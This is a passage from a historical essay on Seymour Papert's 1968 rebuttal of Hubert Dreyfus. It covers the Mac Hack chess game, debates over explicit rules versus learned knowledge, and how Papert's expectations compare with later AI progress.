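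Papert reported that the machine won "effortlessly". Herbert Simon, who watched, called the game "a real cliffhanger" between two weak players, in a remark quoted on the Chess Programming Wiki. Dreyfus described himself as a rank amateur. The chess coach who went through the moves for *The chess game "Hubert Dreyfus vs. Mac Hack Ⅵ" (1967) annotated* (2017) thought that was too generous and called him a beginner.

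Mac Hack's tournaments are better evidence of its strength. Greenblatt recalled that it lost four games and drew one in its first tournament, and won three and drew one in its third. Its best result corresponded to a rating of about 1820, class A in American amateur chess. Dreyfus wrote in 1972 that it had lost every tournament game for two years and was at best class C, two classes below A. Both accounts may be right, since Greenblatt was describing its best tournament and Dreyfus its recent form.

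The quarrel that followed was about what Dreyfus had written. SIGART, the newsletter of a group within the Association for Computing Machinery, printed the game with a phrase from the RAND paper, "no chess program can play even amateur chess". Papert claimed that the newsletter added no other comment, but the item reportedly ran under a headline joking that a ten-year-old could beat the machine and the machine could beat Dreyfus. Dreyfus protested that he had been stating a fact about existing programs, not making a prediction.

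Dreyfus was right about that sentence, and later writers have made him sound more foolish than he was. He had reported that one program, by Newell, Shaw and Simon, lost to a ten-year-old novice in 1960. *MacHack Attack* (Wall, 2008) turns this into a claim that no program could beat a ten-year-old. A post on the blog of CASTAC, a group of anthropologists who study science and computing, similarly says he believed a computer couldn't beat even a child. Greenblatt remembered him saying that computers would never be any good at chess.

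However, Dreyfus had also predicted in the RAND paper that significant developments in the area containing chess "must await computers of an entirely different sort". Papert asked whether Mac Hack was a significant development. If it was, Dreyfus's method had misled him about chess and might mislead him elsewhere. If it wasn't, "significant" meant something close to a world championship, and researchers who hoped only for ordinary human competence weren't deluded. Dreyfus's complaint about the misquotation doesn't answer this argument.

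### Simon's honesty

In 1957 Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. Dreyfus charged that Simon and his colleagues kept silent while their program lost its few games, and that Simon then published an article in October 1962 that made the prediction seem nearly fulfilled.

Papert went back to the article and found that it didn't describe a computer program. Simon had tested whether people could find checkmating combinations by following written rules. Simon stated in four places that the rules depended on continuing checks, a restriction that Dreyfus accused him of playing down. Four months later, Newell, Shaw and Simon published a frank account of how badly chess programs played, and Dreyfus cited it himself a few pages after accusing them of silence.

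Dreyfus repeated the accusation almost word for word in 1972. He still said that the article was about a program for chess endgames and left out Wiener's second sentence. In the same book he praised Newell for discussing the problems of the group's programs in December 1962 with "a candor rare in the field". That praise is hard to reconcile with the idea that the group hid its difficulties.

Papert successfully defends Simon's honesty but not his judgment. Papert wrote in his memo that one could more easily accuse AI's leaders, and Simon in particular, of publicly underestimating their achievements and prospects. But Simon had announced in 1957 that there were already machines "that think, that learn and that create", and that within a visible future they would handle the same range of problems as the human mind. When Papert wrote the memo, the ten years Simon had given his chess prediction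 had just run out.

### Know-how and explicit rules

Dreyfus eventually gave up part of the position that Papert had attacked. Replying to Bernard Williams, a philosopher who had reviewed his book, Dreyfus conceded that a catalogue of AI's failures "does not prove the impossibility of intelligent machines". He now argued that anyone who expected a clever computer had to show how to program the context of human life or how to do without it. Ideas such as giving, needing and wanting are connected with so much of that context, he said, that it might be impossible to spell them out in the explicit, context-free form that a program requires.

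Papert's memo is weakest against this version. Dreyfus had complained that a computer storing a large number of facts would take too long to search them. Papert replied that nobody finds a telephone number by reading the whole directory. He was right. In an alphabetical list of a million names, one can find any name in about twenty steps by repeatedly checking the middle and discarding half. But this method works only for someone who already knows which name to look up. Dreyfus's problem was how a program could tell which of a million facts mattered in a new situation. Papert admitted in the same memo that almost nothing was known about a simpler, related problem, which is how quickly a computer can find the stored items most similar to a given one.

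Papert had a better reply, which he presented as a joke. He imagined a sealed computer sorting blocks into two stacks, with no copy of its program available. Observers could describe roughly what it was doing, but might never find the exact rule. Even the program wouldn't give them a rule about blocks, because it consists of instructions for moving data inside the machine. An observer who didn't know what was in the box might conclude that no program could simulate a computer. Papert's point was that a process can follow strict rules at one level even if nobody can state its behaviour as rules at another. If so, the fact that people can't define "game" or say how they recognize a face doesn't prove that a digital computer can't do these things.

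Dreyfus tended to conflate the two levels. He wrote in 1972 that the "global features" Minsky and Papert hoped to use for pattern recognition were only more heuristics, and so not holistic in any interesting sense. That would matter if a machine had to work the way people do, but Papert had asked only whether it could do the same job. Dreyfus was more convincing when he warned that special-purpose rules would pile up until programmers could no longer manage them. This objection doesn't depend on how thinking feels, and it applies directly to symbolic AI, whose programmers had to write the rules themselves. Papert's joke is slight support for it, because programmers can't write a rule for recognizing a face if nobody can state one.

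Dreyfus's argument has recently become popular again. In *Why Is A 60-Year-Old AI Argument Suddenly Everywhere?*, Stager and Martinez describe how teachers, journalists and artists worried about AI have been sharing the story of a philosopher who was right and lost his lunch companions. Stager and Martinez, who write for educators and greatly admire Papert, think these readers are repeating the mistake he complained of in 1968, praising an argument because they like its conclusion. Using two of Papert's terms, they argue that Dreyfus kept mistaking a "Theory Barrier", a limit on what people currently know how to do, for a "Turing Barrier", a limit on what any finite machine can do. In 1965, face recognition looked as though it might be beyond any machine, but it became routine once researchers had better mathematical tools and trained systems on large amounts of data.

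This is a good answer to Dreyfus's claim about digital computers but a poor one to his claim about explicit rules. The claim about digital computers was wrong, as the later record in chess also shows. But the systems that solved face recognition learned from examples, not from rules that researchers wrote down. Stager and Martinez accept that tacit knowledge is very hard to formalize and that Dreyfus's critique had some force against symbolic AI. They don't mention that the training methods came largely from neural networks, an approach Papert had doubted.

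## What Papert thought machines could achieve: judgments beside outcomes

The last part of *Machines Who Think*, "The Tensions of Choice", is about AI's future. According to McCorduck's summaries, chapter 13 (from page 305) is about whether anyone can really create artificial intelligence and, if so, whether anyone should. In chapter 14 (from page 329), she assesses the claim that symbols embodied in a physical system are a key to understanding the mind, and speculates about where the field will go. In the summaries she mentions Weizenbaum, whose *Computer Power and Human Reason* she reviews in these chapters, but not Papert.

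Her memoir records bolder forecasts by other people she interviewed. In the mid-1970s Newell dismissed the common idea that machines and people would each go on doing what they did best. He expected machines to keep getting smarter until there wasn't much left for humans to do. Fredkin thought that mature AIs would find humans dull and might keep them as pets. McCorduck's chapter on the MIT group has nothing comparable from Papert. Evidence of his expectations has to come from other sources, chiefly the memo of January 1968, an interview from 1985 and a talk from 2002. These sources can't replace what he told her, though the memo is only about seven years older than her interviews.

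### Barriers instead of dates

In the memo Papert asked what could prevent an intelligent machine, but gave no date for one. Besides the Turing and Theory Barriers that Stager and Martinez later borrowed, he named two more mundane ones. Economic Barriers, which "are in Washington", keep researchers from trying ideas that might need a hundred man-years of programming or a billion bits of memory. People Barriers come from the shortage of talented people with the right knowledge. He thought these two were the main reasons past experiments had achieved so little.

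The billion bits he had in mind was a lot of memory in 1968. The IBM 7094, the computer he used as his example, held about 1.2 million bits, roughly 850 times less. A billion bits is 125 megabytes, a small fraction of what a cheap phone holds now.

Papert accepted that computers have absolute limits. They can't draw a round square, and no program can decide, for every statement of formal logic, whether it is provable. But people can't do these things either. He thought nobody had shown a limit that keeps machines from reaching ordinary human ability, and that saying there was a limit "somewhere" didn't help researchers unless someone could say where.

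This modest claim has held up well. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, thirty years after Simon's deadline. Programs have since beaten the best players of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* and of Go. McCorduck cites an index of AI progress that shows the error rate for labelling images falling from 28 percent in 2010 to under 3 percent in 2016, compared with about 5 percent for people. All these programs ran on digital computers, the kind of machine Dreyfus had ruled out. Papert hadn't claimed that there was no barrier anywhere, and these results don't prove it.

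He was also right about ping-pong. Dreyfus had doubted that a computer could calculate fast enough to move an arm to the ball. Papert answered that this was a routine question for control engineers, and that his colleagues had already programmed the MIT arm to catch a thrown ball. He thought someone could build a ping-pong player "successfully (but dumbly)" by miniaturizing military technology, and mentioned that the story had started as his joke. By 2024 a robot arm programmed by Google DeepMind could beat beginners at table tennis. It was more of an AI project than he expected, because it had learned its strokes through training.

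Papert predicted that no single success would satisfy the sceptics. If a machine played chess well, they could say that it hadn't learned the game. If it had learned, they could say that it had done so under special conditions and not through free communication in English. He partly agreed, since he compared a program with one skill to an "idiot savant". McCorduck notes that the champion programs of 2017 still faltered when their task changed slightly. The objection is much weaker against today's leading language models, which converse in English, write programs and do mathematics with a single network.

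### What larger computers could change

Papert argued that even if the failures of the 1950s and 1960s showed that some tasks were beyond the computers of the time, one could still ask whether a computer with a thousand or a million times the capacity would do better. He complained that Dreyfus never asked this, and that Dreyfus's theory had no number between "twenty" and "enormous".

The argument is sound, but extra capacity helps less in chess than one might think. With Papert's figure of 30 choices per move, a program that examines every sequence must do 900 times as much work to look two moves further ahead, counting each player's move separately. Looking four moves further takes 810,000 times as much, so a computer a million times faster gains only about four moves. Papert expected the mix of exhaustive search and discarding moves to change as computers grew.

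DeepMind's AlphaZero began with only the rules of the game, played against itself many times, and trained a neural network to judge positions and suggest moves. It still looked ahead, but used the network to decide where to look. McCorduck quotes the mathematician Steven Strogatz, who thought that it played chess "intuitively and beautifully", and the writer James Somers, who remarked that this version of the system was by far the simplest as well as the strongest. In 1968, Papert had made a similar observation about Arthur Samuel's checkers program. He thought it was scientifically valuable because it showed that a very simple algorithm could sometimes get the same results as the "holistic", "intuitive" human mind.

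Papert was less prepared for how far such a program could surpass people. He accused Dreyfus of demanding superhuman intelligence, by which he sometimes meant intelligence that never makes mistakes and sometimes intelligence that outdoes the best people, such as Baudelaire at translation or Picasso at seeing. AlphaZero plays chess better than the best people but still makes mistakes, a possibility that Papert hardly discussed.

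Capacity is probably his best judgment about the future of AI. It also turned out to favour neural networks.

### A mind made of small parts

In the early 1970s, between the memo and McCorduck's interviews, Papert and Minsky began work on a theory of how intelligence could come from parts that have none. McCorduck connects the theory with a puzzle that robots raised for Minsky and his students, which was how a camera, a mechanical arm and a computer could produce intelligent behaviour together when each of them is dumb.

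Papert and Minsky answered that every mind, natural or artificial, works this way. For example, when a child builds a tower, one part of the child's mind finds a block, another moves the hand, another closes the fingers, and another checks whether the tower is still standing. Some of these parts follow reliable procedures and others use rules of thumb, but no part of the mind understands towers. Minsky published the fullest version of this idea in *The Society of Mind* in 1986.

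Papert gave his own account in *Seymour Papert*, Schultz's 1985 interview with him in the magazine *Omni*. He said that he and Minsky thought of the mind as many separate, interacting components with no dominant central principles, and no longer regarded logic or coherence as the ultimate form of knowledge. He recalled a debate between Bertrand Russell, who held that mathematics reduces to logic, and Henri Poincaré, who thought that judging mathematics was more like judging beauty. Papert seems to have sympathized with Poincaré.

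In the same interview, Papert gave a similarly structured account of how children come to understand number. Following Piaget, he said that ideas of order, of combining things, and of inside and outside develop separately, and that the idea of number emerges only when they are firmly enough established to join up.

As Papert presented it, the theory did not specify which parts a mind needs or what happens when they conflict. Newell and Simon's usual complaint about MIT, that a theory needed experimental evidence, is partly justified here. Minsky later called the parts "resources" instead of "agents", because readers had imagined little people in the brain. He added that most resources can't communicate directly with most of the others.

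McCorduck writes that the basic idea is now a common assumption. Neural networks are at least consistent with it, since each unit does only simple arithmetic, but almost any physical theory of the mind implies that the mind's smallest parts aren't intelligent. The more interesting claim is that a mind has specialized parts with jobs that a person could name. Engineers don't normally build such parts into today's large networks, so where they exist, training has produced them.

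### Knowledge written down and knowledge learned

Papert's view of where intelligence comes from has had a more mixed history. In the memo he contrasted two theories. According to the "faculty theory", intelligence comes from some special property of the brain, which the theory's believers usually don't specify. According to the "epistemological theory", which he favoured, it emerges from knowledge and from operations on that knowledge which can be defined abstractly.

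Papert accused two opposite camps of holding the faculty theory. Dreyfus and his followers thought that digital computers could never have the special property. "Romantic" cyberneticists expected it to appear in randomly connected or self-organizing machines.

In the 1950s explicit rules had produced some encouraging surprises. In 1956 Minsky proposed some simple heuristics for proving theorems in geometry, and people tried them by hand on the theorem that a triangle with two equal sides has two equal angles. Schoolbooks usually prove this by drawing an extra line down the middle of the triangle, but Minsky's rules led to a proof without one. The proof compares a triangle ABC, in which AB equals AC, with itself read in the other order, ACB. Side AB matches AC, angle A matches itself, and AC matches AB, so the two triangles are congruent and angle B equals angle C.

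The proof wasn't entirely new, and no computer had found it, though people soon said one had. Herbert Gelernter then put the heuristics into a program, and by 1958 it was proving harder theorems with a skill that Papert thought some high school students might envy.

Papert expected face recognition to advance in the same way. The simplest programs combined measurements from a photograph, such as the length of the nose and the distance between the eyes. They made mistakes because they ignored depth, so Woodrow Bledsoe in Texas was starting to write programs that would work out the face's three-dimensional shape. If that wasn't enough, Papert wrote, researchers would give the programs still more structured knowledge. For example, a program might first guess the person's expression, to avoid comparing the lips of a pouting man with those of a smiling one.

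But the systems that solved face recognition learned from examples, without anyone writing rules for expressions such as pouting. Large trained networks have also gone much further in mathematics, and now prove theorems that mathematicians had left open.

The romantics were closer to the truth about method than Papert was. Engineers typically start a network with random connection strengths and let training organize it. But anyone who expected self-organization to be enough was also wrong, because these networks need enormous amounts of data, and it seems reasonable to call much of what they learn from it knowledge. Papert had written that a machine must know about things like shadows and perspective "in some explicit or implicit sense" before it can see. That phrase is broad enough to include what training stores in a network's connections.

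Papert's general claim that an intelligent system needs a great deal of knowledge, and so has to be large, has held up, but his expectation that researchers would work out most of that knowledge themselves has not. He did keep thinking about the alternative, neural networks. In a talk to educators, *Seymour Papert Presentation, NECC June 1991* (Papert, 1991), he said that they raised important questions for thinking about education, and that the picture was more complicated than his reputation as their "villain" suggested.

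### Inner life and social effects

Papert declined to discuss in the memo whether computers have experiences, a question he wanted to keep separate from what machines could achieve. He had noticed, "sometimes with great amazement", how easily people moved from asking whether a mechanical chess champion or secretary was possible to asking whether it would have an inner life like ours or relate to us as people do.

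McCorduck saw an incident at Stanford in 1965 that supports him. Andrei Yershov, a visiting Soviet computer scientist, tried Doctor, a program that imitated a psychotherapist. He knew he was typing to a machine, but when it asked about his family, he began to confide his worries about his wife and children while the students around him tried not to stare. The program could do very little, yet he responded to it almost as he might have to a person. People's responses to a machine are evidently a poor guide to its abilities, and its abilities don't establish whether it experiences anything.

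Papert thought the social consequences mattered. He wrote that robots like those in Isaac Asimov's stories would bring "grave social and psychological problems", and that the phenomenologist Maurice Merleau-Ponty, whom Dreyfus had cited against AI, was relevant to those problems. He sympathized with humanists who feared for the social structure, cultural values and people's image of themselves, but he called it cowardice to respond to "the steady encroachment of the computer" with assurances that it could never reach the uniquely human. He would have liked to write a different essay, about the difficulty of fitting people and machines into one coherent system of thought.

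By 1985 Papert had a more specific concern, that technocrats would shape the computer culture if humanists stayed away. Schultz had asked him about the fear that computers would do away with people's irrational side. Papert said educators had presented computing as rigid and purely logical, so people were naturally afraid of it. He compared this to keeping pigs in dirty sties and then calling them filthy animals. A culture shaped by technocrats would repel humanists even more, and he thought this increased the culture's "1984 potential", a reference to George Orwell's novel.

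Papert's remarks only partly resemble later worries about AI risk. McCorduck cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who in 2014 called learning to control AI the essential human task of the century. Papert worried about what people would do with computers and how they would come to see themselves, and he didn't describe machines that escape control. He was closer to Rosalind Picard, an MIT researcher whom McCorduck quotes asking whether AI was giving wealth and power to fewer and fewer people.

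Minsky came closer to Bostrom's subject. *The Mind of the Machine*, an essay from the late 1960s, quotes him as saying it was unreasonable to expect machines to become nearly as intelligent as people and then stop. Once they crossed the threshold, he said, "the world will not be the same". Papert probably knew this view well, but he didn't discuss it in the memo.

### The cosmic question

In 2002, Papert complained that AI had become trivial and described what it had given up. According to MIT News, he said the field had begun with a "cosmic question", which he phrased as two: could people make a machine to rival human intelligence, and could they make one that would help them understand intelligence in general? He said AI then became "a victim of its own worldly success". People discovered that programs could help robots assemble cars or do accounting, and the field settled for improving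 business.

Papert's complaint was understandable in 2002, but it is now oddly out of date. Large companies openly pursue a machine to rival human intelligence, and they pay for the computers in large part through worldly success.

Understanding intelligence probably mattered more to Papert. He told Evenson in 1997 that he had first looked at computers "as a way to understand the mind". An explicit theory of knowledge would have served both of his aims, because anyone who could write the program would also know how it worked. The builders of a trained network, however, know how they trained it but can't simply read from its billions of connection strengths how it recognizes a face or finds a proof.
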